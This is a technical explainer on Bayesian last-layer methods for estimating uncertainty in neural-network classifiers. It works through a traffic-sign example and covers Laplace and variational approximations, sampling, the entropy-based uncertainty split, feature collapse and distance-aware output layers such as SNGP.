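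They preferred to pick the variance that gives high confidence on held-out familiar images and near-equal class probabilities on unfamiliar ones, for which they used random noise. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) does the same with a small amount of in-sample and out-of-sample patient data. A variance that makes the model doubtful enough about noise may still leave it too confident about a yellow diamond sign. A developer who has American signs to tune on could also train on them.

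MacKay's framework selects, without any extra images, the prior under which the training labels are most probable, averaged over all possible weights. This averaged probability, called the marginal likelihood, is lower when the prior is too narrow to include good weights or so wide that good weights are rare.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, found a flaw in the usual way of choosing the prior. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output for any image. Two networks that differ only in this way are the same classifier, yet the usual procedure can choose different priors for them and give different uncertainties.

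The example shows this effect even with a fixed prior. If the feature extractor doubled the scale of its pictogram feature, the American sign would have features (2, 6). The pictogram weight would be halved, but it is zero, so the standard network would still give 98.2%. With the prior variance still 4, s² would be 0.16 + 4 × 36 = 144.16, and the Bayesian confidence would fall from 73.6% to 62.9%, even though the sign and the classifier's predictions are the same.

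Pal and Rai address this by rescaling every network to a standard form before choosing the prior. The standard form fixes the balance between incoming and outgoing weights at each unit. They proved that equivalent networks, which classify identically, then get the same prior and the same uncertainty, but the procedure cannot supply the missing evidence about pictograms.

### Scaling up the features

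A standard ReLU network becomes fully confident when an input moves far enough out along almost any straight line. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig's main theorem concerns the same situation with a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. Suppose all the features grow by a factor α. The mean of the logit grows by α as well, and the variance by α², so the standard deviation grows by α. In the formula

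αm / √(1 + πα²s²/8)

the 1 soon becomes negligible, α cancels out, and the adjusted logit approaches m / √(πs²/8). The confidence approaches

sigmoid(|m| / √(πs²/8))

which is below one whenever s² is above zero.

For the American sign, this limit is 74.3%. Doubling the sign's features raises the Bayesian layer's confidence only from 73.6% to 74.1%, compared with 98.2% to 99.97% for the standard network.

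The limit along the direction of the German sign, (2, 0.1), is 99.99994%. This is below one, as the theorem requires, but for a car it is practically the same as certainty. The training data determined the yellow-diamond weight precisely, so the layer is almost as confident as a standard network when it extrapolates along that feature. It would have practically no uncertainty about an image with 50 times the normal amount of "yellow diamond", even though such an image would be very strange.

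The theorem itself gives a ceiling that holds for every direction at once:

limit ≤ sigmoid(‖w̄‖ / √(πλ/8))

Here ‖w̄‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance that S has in any direction. In the example, the length is 2 and λ is 0.04, which gives a ceiling of 99.99999%. More training data make λ smaller, which weakens the guarantee by pushing the ceiling closer to 100%.

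Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with Bayesian last layers on random noise scaled up 2,000 times. Average confidence was 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network but 99.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits. The researchers suggest that the digit network's posterior variances may have been too small.

The proof covers two classes and a fixed ReLU feature extractor. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction keeps the limit below one, even if it isn't a posterior fitted to data. Kristiadi and colleagues tried an unfitted Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Its confidence leveled off far from the training data but had no sensible structure near it. The posterior is useful mainly near the training data, because its variance depends on how well the data constrain each direction. This matters for the American sign, whose features are not especially large.

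### Variance that grows faster

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig addressed the weak limit a year later in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2021). They explain that the limit is weak because the logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. If the variance grew with α³ instead of α², the adjusted logit would shrink in proportion to 1/√α, and the confidence would fall towards 50%.

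The required cubic growth in variance comes from adding a second source of uncertainty, a random function with a mean of zero. For a single input x, this function can be pictured as infinitely many extra ReLU features placed at regular intervals along the axis, each with its own random weight. The feature at position c outputs zero until x passes c and then grows as x − c. Near the origin, almost none of the features are active, so the function adds almost no variance. Further out, more are active and each contributes more. Adding up (x − c)² over all positions c between 0 and x gives x³/3.

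A mirror-image set covers negative values, and for an input with many numbers, the method averages their variances. Centring the data near the origin ensures that familiar inputs get almost no extra variance. Because the random function has a mean of zero, it does not change the mean logits. The method can be added to a trained Bayesian network without retraining. A theorem for any number of classes C shows that, under the method's approximation of the probabilities, confidence far from the data tends to 1/C, which is about 2.3% for 43 classes.

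The confidence can fall slowly. Suppose the added variance along the German sign's direction is 0.04α³, making the total 0.20α² + 0.04α³. The confidence stays at 97.9% at the sign itself, then is 99.97% at ten times the features, 95.7% at a hundred times and 73.2% at a thousand times. It rises before it falls, and how soon it falls depends on the size of the added variance, which someone has to choose.

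Behaviour close to the data matters more for the American sign, and the basic version has little effect there. An image whose pixels look ordinary can still have unusual features, so Kristiadi and colleagues also add random functions of the features inside the network. They can tune the size of these functions on familiar images alone or on familiar images together with noise. Tuning with noise improved detection of unfamiliar images but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones, because a single multiplier cannot give high variance to unfamiliar images and low variance to nearby familiar ones.

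A non-Bayesian network can also lose confidence far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose logit is a sum of squared features with positive weights. As the features grow, the ordinary logits grow linearly and the extra logit grows quadratically, so far enough from the data the extra class takes nearly all the probability. Because the method uses fixed weights, it doesn't show which weights the training data left uncertain.

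### Forty-three classes

The real classifier has 43 logits instead of one. Each class has its own uncertain weights, so an image produces 43 means, 43 variances and a covariance for every pair of classes. The average of a softmax over such a distribution has no exact formula (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025, *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*).

The standard method is to sample. The car runs the feature extractor, which takes the most computation, only once. It then computes the means and covariances of the logits and repeatedly draws a random set of 43 logits from that distribution. It applies the softmax to each draw and averages the resulting probabilities. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) uses 30 draws per prediction to classify sleep stages. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig used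 100 in most of their 2020 last-layer experiments.

Averaging only a few draws gives a noisy estimate for unfamiliar signs, the images that matter here. In the two-class example, individual draws for the American sign scatter around the average of 73.8% with a standard deviation of about 38 points. An average of 30 draws is typically off by about 7 points, and an average of 100 by about 4. Mucsányi and colleagues add that the time and memory needed for a given precision grow in proportion to the number of classes.

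One way to avoid sampling is to extend the two-class formula, dividing each logit by its own square root before the softmax:

p_k ≈ e^(m_k/r_k) / (e^(m_1/r_1) + … + e^(m_K/r_K)), where r_k = √(1 + πs_k²/8)

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig used this version, which ignores the covariances between classes, for their proof about 1/C. Mucsányi and colleagues propose replacing the softmax. In one version of their method, each class gets its own sigmoid, and the network divides each of the 43 results by their sum. The two-class formula then gives the average of each sigmoid, leaving only the division. They found that this gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling from a softmax, although the full benefit requires training the network with the new output function.

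The guarantee that the predicted class never changes does not hold for more than two classes. Suppose one class has a logit of 10 with no uncertainty, and two others have independent logits with means of 9.9 and very large variances. The first class has the highest logit only when both of the others fall below 10, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each of the others has the highest logit about three eighths of the time, so each gets a higher average probability than the first class, which a standard network would have chosen.

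### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

A low average probability doesn't show why the classifier is unsure. Suppose a German sign is so badly blurred that its features are (0, 0.1). Its logit has a mean of 0 and a variance of only 0.04, so every plausible setting of the weights gives a probability near 50%. For the American sign, most settings give confident predictions, but those predictions conflict. Ranking by confidence makes the blurred sign (50%) look more uncertain than the American one (74%), yet only the conflicting predictions for the American sign show that the classifier lacks knowledge.

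The usual way to separate these cases relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability. With two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50% each, and with 43 equally likely classes it is 5.4 bits.

The entropy of the average prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of the individual predictions measures the aleatoric part, meaning the doubt that would remain even if someone revealed the correct weights. The difference is the epistemic part:

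epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(individual predictions)

This difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the amount by which knowing the weights would reduce the uncertainty about the label. It is zero when all settings of the weights give the same label probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg say the split is standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for choosing which new examples to label.

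| Sign | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German priority road, (2, 0.1) | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.003 |
| American warning sign, (2, 3) | 0.830 | 0.244 | 0.586 |
| Blurred German sign, (0, 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The blurred sign has the highest total uncertainty, but the American sign has by far the highest epistemic uncertainty. The car can compute all three numbers from the logits it has already drawn, so the split takes almost no extra computation. However, the split also depends on the prior. With a prior variance of 0.25, the American sign's mutual information would be much lower.

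The number of draws limits what the split can show. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note that mutual information computed from a few draws is too low on average, and show that the two parts cannot vary independently when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, where N is the number of draws. With 30 draws, that boundary is 0.033 bits. A prediction made at 99.9% confidence has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so many of a good classifier's predictions fall below it. When total uncertainty is very close to zero, the epistemic part is always smaller than the aleatoric part, regardless of what the network has learned.

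Christensen and colleagues tested separately trained networks and networks with randomly disabled units, where every extra draw requires running a whole network again. A Bayesian last layer draws only logits, so it can take hundreds or thousands of draws and largely avoid this limit.

More draws do not answer a second objection, which concerns the measure itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites earlier proofs that mutual information lacks properties one would expect of a measure of ignorance. For example, it is not always at its maximum when the model knows nothing at all. The alternative adopted there splits the variance of each class's label instead of the entropy:

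p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Here p is the probability one draw assigns to the class, and p̄ is the average over the draws. The last term, the epistemic part, is 0.141 for the American sign and about 0.0001 for the German one, so both measures single out the same sign in this example.

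## How the distribution over the weights is computed

The example has so far taken the posterior's mean (2, 0) and covariance diag(0.04, 4) as given. For a real last layer, a program has to calculate both from the training images. The methods differ in how much computation they need and which shapes of posterior they allow.

### From whole networks to the last layer

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. MacKay fitted a Gaussian to the posterior, using a technique that *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) dates to the 18th century. Neal drew random samples from the posterior. Both methods gave every weight a distribution, which required a great deal of computation as networks grew to millions of weights.

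Giving a distribution to only the last layer takes much less computation than giving one to every layer. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) cites examples of this approach from 2008, 2010 and 2014, and uses it to choose training settings for other neural networks. Testing one setting means training a whole network, so Snoek and colleagues wanted a model that predicts how well an untried setting will do and how uncertain that prediction is. The computation for the usual tool, a Gaussian process, grows with the cube of the number of trials, so ten times as many trials take a thousand times as long.

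Snoek and colleagues trained an ordinary network with about 50 features on the trials so far, then replaced its last layer with Bayesian linear regression. With this method, computation grew only in proportion to the number of trials. They chose features with a bounded range because ReLU features, which have no upper limit, could make the uncertainty extremely large.

### Exact regression

Bayesian linear regression gives the exact formula for the posterior of a last layer that predicts a number, such as the distance to a sign. The inputs are the features of N training examples, stacked in a table Φ with one row per example, and the correct answers t. The formula also needs the variance of the noise in those answers, σ_e², and the prior variance of the weights, σ_w²:

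S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ_e² + I/σ_w²)⁻¹

w̄ = SΦᵀt/σ_e²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. The product ΦᵀΦ adds up the evidence in each direction, and the inversion turns more evidence into a smaller variance. For a new input, the prediction is w̄ · φ, and its variance is φᵀSφ plus σ_e² for the noise. The computation needs only one pass over the training data, but the inversion time grows with the cube of the number of features.

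The two variances still have to come from somewhere. Marginal-likelihood training chooses both by MacKay's criterion for the prior, the averaged probability of the training answers, and can train the feature extractor in the same way. It then minimises, apart from a constant,

‖t − Φw̄‖²/(2σ_e²) + ‖w̄‖²/(2σ_w²) + ½ log det(S⁻¹) + N log σ_e + n log σ_w

where n is the number of features. The first two terms penalise wrong predictions and large weights. The determinant, det, condenses S⁻¹ into a single number that grows as the posterior gets narrower.

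Harrison and colleagues warn that this can make the posterior much too narrow, because the features are so flexible. The averaging protects against overfitting only in the last layer, while the feature extractor may have millions of weights, each with a single fitted value. Those weights can produce features that match the training answers almost perfectly. The fitted noise σ_e² then shrinks, and if the ratio of σ_w² to σ_e² is fixed, the posterior variance shrinks in proportion.

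Training the features by maximizing the marginal likelihood is also awkward. Ordinary training uses small batches of examples, but the marginal likelihood depends on all the examples at once, and its gradient involves a matrix inversion at every step. Snoek and colleagues therefore trained the features with an ordinary loss and fitted the Bayesian layer afterwards. They tried both approaches and got similar results.

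Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, still prefer the marginal likelihood. They remove the inversion by training w̄ like any other weight, and prove that the best solution stays the same. They argue that the determinant term helps because it pushes the training features into a smaller subspace, so that unfamiliar inputs stand out by falling outside it. Their evidence comes from small simulations, so it does not establish whether the marginal likelihood is also the better choice for image classifiers.

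### Measuring extrapolation

Fiedler and Lucia's more widely useful result explains what the variance φᵀSφ measures. They try to rebuild a new input's features as a mixture of the training features. The mixing weights ν must add up to one, and a remainder e makes up whatever the mixture cannot reach. The "affine cost" is the smallest possible value of

‖ν‖² + α‖e‖², where α = σ_w²/σ_e²

They prove that φᵀSφ equals σ_e² times this cost, provided that the prior leaves the layer's constant unrestricted.

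Suppose the sign features from the example feed a layer that predicts distance, and the training set has 175 priority signs at (2, 0.1) and 175 other signs at (−2, 0.1). An equal mixture of the priority signs exactly reproduces a new German priority sign, which gives a variance of 1/175, or about 0.006. Every mixture has a pictogram feature of 0.1, so it misses that of the American sign at (2, 3) by 2.9, which adds 2.9²α = 8.41α to the variance. With α = 4, the American sign's variance is nearly 6,000 times that of the German sign.

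The fitted α can be wrong because the training signs never need a remainder, so they provide almost no evidence about how heavily to penalise one. In a demonstration with three training points, Fiedler and Lucia found that raising α above its fitted value barely changed the marginal likelihood but clearly improved the probabilities on test points, until α was so high that the predictions became too vague.

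They correct this by first training on the marginal likelihood and then, with everything else fixed, choosing the α that gives held-out answers the highest probability. This choice requires held-out examples that lie outside the mixtures of the training data, so held-out German signs cannot determine α, just as they cannot determine the prior variance in classification.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

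For classification, the simplest method starts from a finished network. The training loss, summed over all images and including weight decay, is the negative logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant. Near its lowest point, the loss looks like a bowl:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w̄) + ½(w − w̄)ᵀH(w − w̄)

H is the curvature, or Hessian, a table that describes how steeply the bowl rises in every direction. A quadratic bowl in the negative logarithm corresponds to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. The Laplace approximation uses this Gaussian as the posterior:

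1. Train the network as usual and keep the last-layer weights as the mean w̄.
2. Run the training images through it once and record their features and predicted probabilities.
3. Add up the curvature H from these records and the prior.
4. Invert H to get the covariance S.

With two classes, the curvature is

H = I/σ₀² + sum over training images of p(1 − p)φφᵀ

For K classes, p(1 − p) becomes a K-by-K table with p_j(1 − p_j) on the diagonal and −p_jp_k elsewhere. Each of the 350 German signs contributes 0.0177 × 2² = 0.071 to the curvature for the yellow-diamond weight. The example's variance of 0.04 comes from their total contribution of about 24.7.

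H would be far too large for a whole network because its size grows with the square of the number of weights. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) therefore applies the method only to the last layer and leaves the other weights at their trained values. A whole network's loss can also curve downwards in some directions, where the formula would give a negative variance, whereas the loss of a linear last layer never curves downwards. Daxberger and colleagues provide a software library that uses the last-layer version by default.

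The calculation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, but in the example it stopped earlier, when the yellow-diamond weight was 2. With 350 signs and a prior variance of 4, the loss keeps falling until that weight is about 3.36. At the minimum, the standard network is 99.9% confident about both signs. Very confident predictions add little curvature to the loss, so the variance of the weight is 0.52 instead of 0.04. The Bayesian confidence is about 99% for the German sign and 84% for the American one, compared with 98% and 74% at a weight of 2. Stopping training early therefore changes the uncertainty as well as the weights.

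### Storing the covariance

The example has two weights, but a real last layer has tens of thousands. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features, so a last layer for 43 classes has 2,048 × 43 = 88,064 weights, not counting the constants. The full covariance has one row and one column for each weight (*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, 2021).

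| Form of the covariance | Numbers to store | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88,064² = 7.76 billion | 31 GB |
| Dense within each class, zero between classes | 43 × 2,048² = 180 million | 721 MB |
| Kronecker-factored | 2,048² + 43² = 4.2 million | 17 MB |
| Diagonal | 88,064 | 0.35 MB |

The dense version is impractical in a car because calculating the variances and covariances of the 43 logits for a single sign would take several billion multiplications, about as many as running ResNet-50. Inverting the matrix takes roughly 700 trillion operations, but that happens only once, in a data centre.

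The Kronecker-factored version stores one table for the features and one for the classes and multiplies their entries together. It keeps the links between features but gives every class the same pattern of uncertainty across those features.

The diagonal version drops all the links between weights, which can hide the uncertainty that matters. In the earlier example, the separate "yellow" and "diamond-shaped" features both equal 2 on priority signs and −2 on other signs. With the same curvature as before, the dense covariance gives the difference between their weights a variance of 8, while the diagonal version gives it 0.08 because it treats each weight as well determined on its own. A yellow sign of another shape, with features (2, −2), would then seem almost as familiar as the priority sign.

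### Variational Bayesian last layers

Harrison and colleagues skip the curvature calculation. Their variational Bayesian last layer begins with a Gaussian for each class, with mean w̄_k and covariance S_k, and adjusts both by gradient descent like ordinary weights. The goal is again a high marginal likelihood. Since this has no exact formula for a softmax, they maximise a quantity that can never exceed it (after taking the logarithm and dividing by N, the number of training images):

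average of [w̄_y · φ − log Σ_k exp(w̄_k · φ + ½(φᵀS_kφ + σ_k²))] − KL/N

The average is over the training images, and y is each image's correct class. The first term, w̄_y · φ, is that class's mean logit. Without the variances, subtracting the logarithm would give the log-probability of the correct class, the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The term φᵀS_kφ is the variance of the logit. Half of this variance is added to each logit inside the sum, so uncertainty about a training image lowers the score. For a German priority sign with a logit of 4 and a variance of 0.20, the log-probability is −0.018, and the added variance lowers the score to −0.116. Training therefore reduces the variance in directions where the training images have large features. The σ_k² term allows for extra noise in the logits, such as from wrong labels, and can be zero.

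KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. This penalty keeps the variance near its prior value in directions where the images have little effect on the score. Dividing by N weakens the penalty as the training set grows.

The bound is not tight. Averaging the log-probability over the weights for the same German sign would give about −0.020, so the formula's penalty for uncertainty is too large. Harrison and colleagues accept this because the formula needs no random draws during training. It is also an average over images, so it can be estimated from small batches.

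The looseness affects the posterior. For fixed means, the covariance that maximises the bound satisfies

S_k⁻¹ = I/σ₀² + sum over training images of p̃_kφφᵀ

where p̃_k is the probability of class k after the half-variances have gone into the logits. The Laplace formula has p(1 − p) in the same place. A priority sign recognised with 98.2% confidence counts for 0.98 here and 0.018 there, about 55 times as much evidence.

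With the 350 German signs and the mean kept at (2, 0), a dense S gives the American sign a confidence of 78%, close to the 76% from the Laplace formula without the earlier simplification. A diagonal S has no term for the covariance between the two weights, so both variances have to shrink. This raises the confidence to 92%, enough to pass a 90% threshold.

This is the discriminative version, which keeps the usual softmax layer. The generative version describes each class as a Gaussian distribution in feature space, with an uncertain centre. It scores an image for each class by how well the image fits that class's distribution and how common the class is. Its predictions have an exact formula, but Harrison and colleagues had to restrict the covariances to diagonal matrices to keep the computation manageable.

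The two versions give different results for an American sign. Suppose there are two clouds centred on (2, 0.1) and (−2, 0.1), with a variance of 1 in each direction and negligible uncertainty about the centres. The sign is so much closer to the "priority road" cloud that its probability for that class is 99.97%, but its density in that cloud is only 1.5% of the density at the centre. The generative version can therefore flag the sign by its low density, despite the high class probability. In practice, Harrison and colleagues found the trained densities rather weak at detecting unfamiliar images and got better results by re-estimating the clouds after training. The re-estimated clouds made the class probabilities far too confident, so the researchers used those clouds only for detection.

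A developer can train the feature extractor and the Bayesian layer together, or freeze a finished extractor and train only the layer, starting from the existing weights. Training both together could make the posterior too narrow again, but Harrison and colleagues report that the randomness of small batches prevented this in practice. The discriminative version also works well when added to a finished extractor, while the generative version does much worse that way.

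The computation per image grows with the number of classes times the square of the number of features, or only in proportion to the number of features if the covariances are diagonal. In a test with ten classes, a training step took 5% longer with the discriminative version than with a standard network, and 13% longer with the generative version. For 2,048 features and 43 classes, computing the variances takes about 180 million multiplications per sign, which is a few percent of the work of running ResNet-50. Unlike the Laplace method, the discriminative version doesn't invert a large matrix, but the developer must choose the prior before training and retrain the layer to change it.

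### Sampling without a Gaussian

The methods so far use Gaussians, which are symmetric, but a classifier's true posterior often isn't. In the example, with the pictogram weight held at zero, the most plausible yellow-diamond weight is 3.36. The Laplace Gaussian makes weights of 2 and 4.72, both 1.36 away, each 17% as plausible as the peak. Under the true posterior, they are 0.7% and 37% as plausible, respectively, because a weight that is too small fits the training signs poorly, while one that is too large is penalized only slightly.

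Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues (2025), in *Last Layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, draw samples from the posterior without assuming any particular shape. They first train the network normally, remove its last layer and store the features of all the training data. They then start a new last layer with random weights and repeat the following steps:

1. Treat the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the loss, including the prior's penalty, and give the ball a random push.
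2. Follow its path in small steps, using the slope of the landscape.
3. Accept or reject the end point as the next sample by comparing its plausibility with that of the starting point.

The comparison in step 3 uses a ratio, so the unknown total in Bayes' rule cancels out. Early samples still depend on the random start, so the program discards them as "burn-in". Vellenga and colleagues tried burn-ins of 10 to 200 samples and then kept 2 to 50 samples. For a new input, the network calculates the features once, applies each stored last layer to them and averages the probabilities.

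Using extra samples adds very little computation at this stage. In their video network, extracting the features took about 361 billion operations, and each additional last layer took fewer than 10,000. For the sign classifier, 50 stored layers would occupy about 18 MB. Drawing the samples takes the most computation because each small step uses all the training examples. Their last layers had fewer than 5,000 weights, compared with 88,064 here, so it is unclear how well the method would scale.

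Gillis and Trappenberg describe Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on whole networks as a gold-standard reference, and approximations that need less computation often differ from it substantially. The method is a reliable reference only if its samples cover the posterior. In Vellenga and colleagues' runs, successive samples were so similar that, for most weights, 50 of them held only as much information as a few independent samples. The results also varied with the random seed and the prior, and the method did not consistently beat other last-layer methods on driver videos.

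### Learning the prior

The prior has so far been a Gaussian centred on zero. Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, instead learn it from the training data. Their method is inspired by deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. They treat an ensemble's trained weights as both a learned prior and the resulting posterior, since all of those weights already fit the data as well as possible.

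To get many sets of last-layer weights from one network, the method discards the original last-layer weights after ordinary training and trains a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns random Gaussian numbers into new sets of weights. Training adjusts the flow so that the weights it produces give the correct labels a high log-probability on average. There is no KL penalty, because the prior and the posterior are the same distribution. At test time, the program draws several sets of weights from the flow and averages their predictions. Training the flow together with the feature extractor worked for small classifiers but was slow and unstable for larger ones.

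The flow's distribution can have almost any shape, but little in the training objective keeps it wide. Villecroze and colleagues rely on the flow's invertibility, which prevents it from collapsing to a single point, to preserve some variety in the weights. That may not preserve enough uncertainty about the American sign. The German signs barely constrain the pictogram weight, so its final spread depends largely on the flow's initialization and how long it trained. A fixed Gaussian prior at least makes the choice of spread explicit. In their experiments, the method did about as well as others that require similar computation, but not consistently better. They attribute this to the simplifications that made the computation manageable.

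All of these methods run the feature extractor only once per image at test time:

| Method | Does the feature extractor need retraining? | Work after the single pass | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regression | Only if the marginal likelihood trains the features | One formula | The output is a number with Gaussian noise |
| Last-layer Laplace | No | One approximate formula, or many cheap draws of the logits | The posterior is nearly Gaussian around a minimum of the loss |
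| Variational, discriminative | No, but joint training is possible | Many cheap draws of the logits | The posterior is Gaussian, with no links between classes |
| Variational, generative | Yes, for good results | One formula | The features of each class form a Gaussian cloud |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | No | One last-layer calculation per stored sample | The samples cover the posterior |
| Empirical Bayes | No | One last-layer calculation per draw | The learned distribution stays varied enough |

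## What the layer misses when the lower layers are fixed

The Bayesian layer's confidence in the American sign fell to 73.6% because the feature extractor gave the sign a pictogram feature of 3 instead of 0.1. An extractor that ignored pictograms inside yellow diamonds would give the American sign the German sign's features, (2, 0.1), and the layer would be 97.9% confident about both.

When a network maps visibly different inputs to nearly the same features, researchers call it feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats it as an obstacle for methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through the network.

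### Why training discards differences

Training rewards the extractor for separating the 43 German classes, and keeping a difference that never matters in the German data earns nothing. Suppose p measures the amount of black symbol in the patch, from 0 to 3, and y is 1 on a yellow background and 0 elsewhere. A unit in the extractor could compute either of these:

ReLU(p) or ReLU(p − 4y)

The units ReLU(p) and ReLU(p − 4y) both give 3 for a German warning triangle with a bold symbol and 0 for the German priority sign, which has no symbol. None of the 43 classes has a black symbol on yellow, so the units agree on every training image and lead to the same loss. For the American sign, ReLU(p) gives 3, but ReLU(p − 4y) gives 0, the same as for the priority sign. The random starting weights may decide which unit a network learns.

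Some training objectives actively favour collapse. In deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process sits on top of the extractor and the two train together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs, and its uncertainty usually grows with distance from the training examples. Its training objective includes a penalty,

log det(K + σ²I)

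where K is a table of similarities between the training examples' features and σ² is the noise variance. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, prove that this penalty pushes the extractor towards features that lie along a line.

If the output layer is linear, this is the same determinant, apart from constants, as the one in the marginal likelihood that Fiedler and Lucia recommend for training the features. Their argument for this holds only if the features of unfamiliar inputs stay outside the small subspace that the training features occupy. That condition failed in a two-dimensional demonstration by van Amersfoort and colleagues, where the extractor flattened the whole plane onto a line and placed a point from an unrelated area on top of one of the classes.

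The proof does not cover ordinary cross-entropy training, which does not push towards collapse as directly but does not prevent it. A developer would not notice collapse from the error rate. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows on a toy problem that networks with and without collapsed features can have the same test accuracy. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) therefore recommends testing for collapse with chosen features. For the sign classifier, a developer could paste black symbols onto German priority signs and check whether φ changes, but such a test covers only the differences someone thought of.

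### Extractors that preserve distances

One reply to this objection is to constrain the extractor so that it cannot map different images too close together. The best-known method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*.

If an unfamiliar input could mean anything, a classifier gets the best worst-case score by mixing its own prediction with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by the chance that the input is of a familiar kind. If a 43-class network gives "priority road" 98.2% but the sign has only a 10% chance of being familiar, the mixture gives 0.1 × 98.2% + 0.9 × 2.3% = 11.9%, where 2.3% is an equal share among the 43 classes. Estimating the chance that a sign is familiar requires some measure of how far it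 is from the training data.

SNGP preserves distances with the help of residual blocks, which many image networks already have. A residual block adds its calculation g(x) to its input x instead of replacing x. If g changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, a block can shrink the distance between two inputs at most to 1 − α times its old value and stretch it at most to 1 + α times. For an extractor h with B such blocks,

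(1 − α)^B ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^B ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. To enforce the limit on g, SNGP uses spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a table of weights is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. After each training step, the program estimates this norm and scales the weights down if it exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, two images can end up a thousand times closer together than they started. The formula also assumes that a block's output has the same size as its input, but image classifiers shrink the image as they process it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that SNGP doesn't constrain batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers between layers. They found that this step could stretch distances up to about twelvefold in trained networks,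 so they constrained it too.

Even so, the constraint seems to help a lot in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested two deep-kernel methods trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With the constraint, the AUROC rose from 0.498, about what guessing would give, to 0.959 for one method and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other, while accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

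*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. It also tested another remedy, training the network to reconstruct its input from the features, but features that didn't help classification could still vanish completely. Preserving such features can also hurt performance. A network trained on ordinary handwritten digits did worse on coloured ones when it had to keep information about colour.

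The constraint also relies on a fixed measure of distance, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns is hard to choose for data such as images. For example, adding a black cross over 15% of a 30 by 30 pixel yellow patch (red 1, green 0.8, blue 0) moves it a distance of about 15 in pixel values, while halving its brightness moves it about 19. An extractor that preserved pixel distances exactly would therefore place a shaded German sign farther from familiar signs than an American one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, describes the relation between pixel distance and distance in meaning as complex.

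### An output layer that measures distance

SNGP also replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The similarity of two images is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. It is 1 for identical features and falls quickly towards zero as d grows. Far from the training data, the mean logit returns to zero and the variance to its prior value.

In the running example, the American sign's features are 2.9 away from the German sign's, so their similarity is 0.015. If an exact Gaussian process gave the German sign a logit of 4, it would give the American sign a logit of about 0.06.

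| Output layer | American sign, (2, 3) | Very bright German sign, (4, 0.2) | American sign after collapse, (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.2% | 99.97% | 98.2% |
| Bayesian, linear | 73.6% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian process | 51% | 61% | 98% |

(The percentages are the confidence in "priority road". The Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1.)

The Gaussian process gives uncertain predictions for both unusual signs, whereas the linear Bayesian layer's prediction for the very bright one is nearly certain. After collapse, all three layers give confident predictions. Liu and colleagues found that the distance constraint and the new output layer detected unfamiliar images better together than either did alone.

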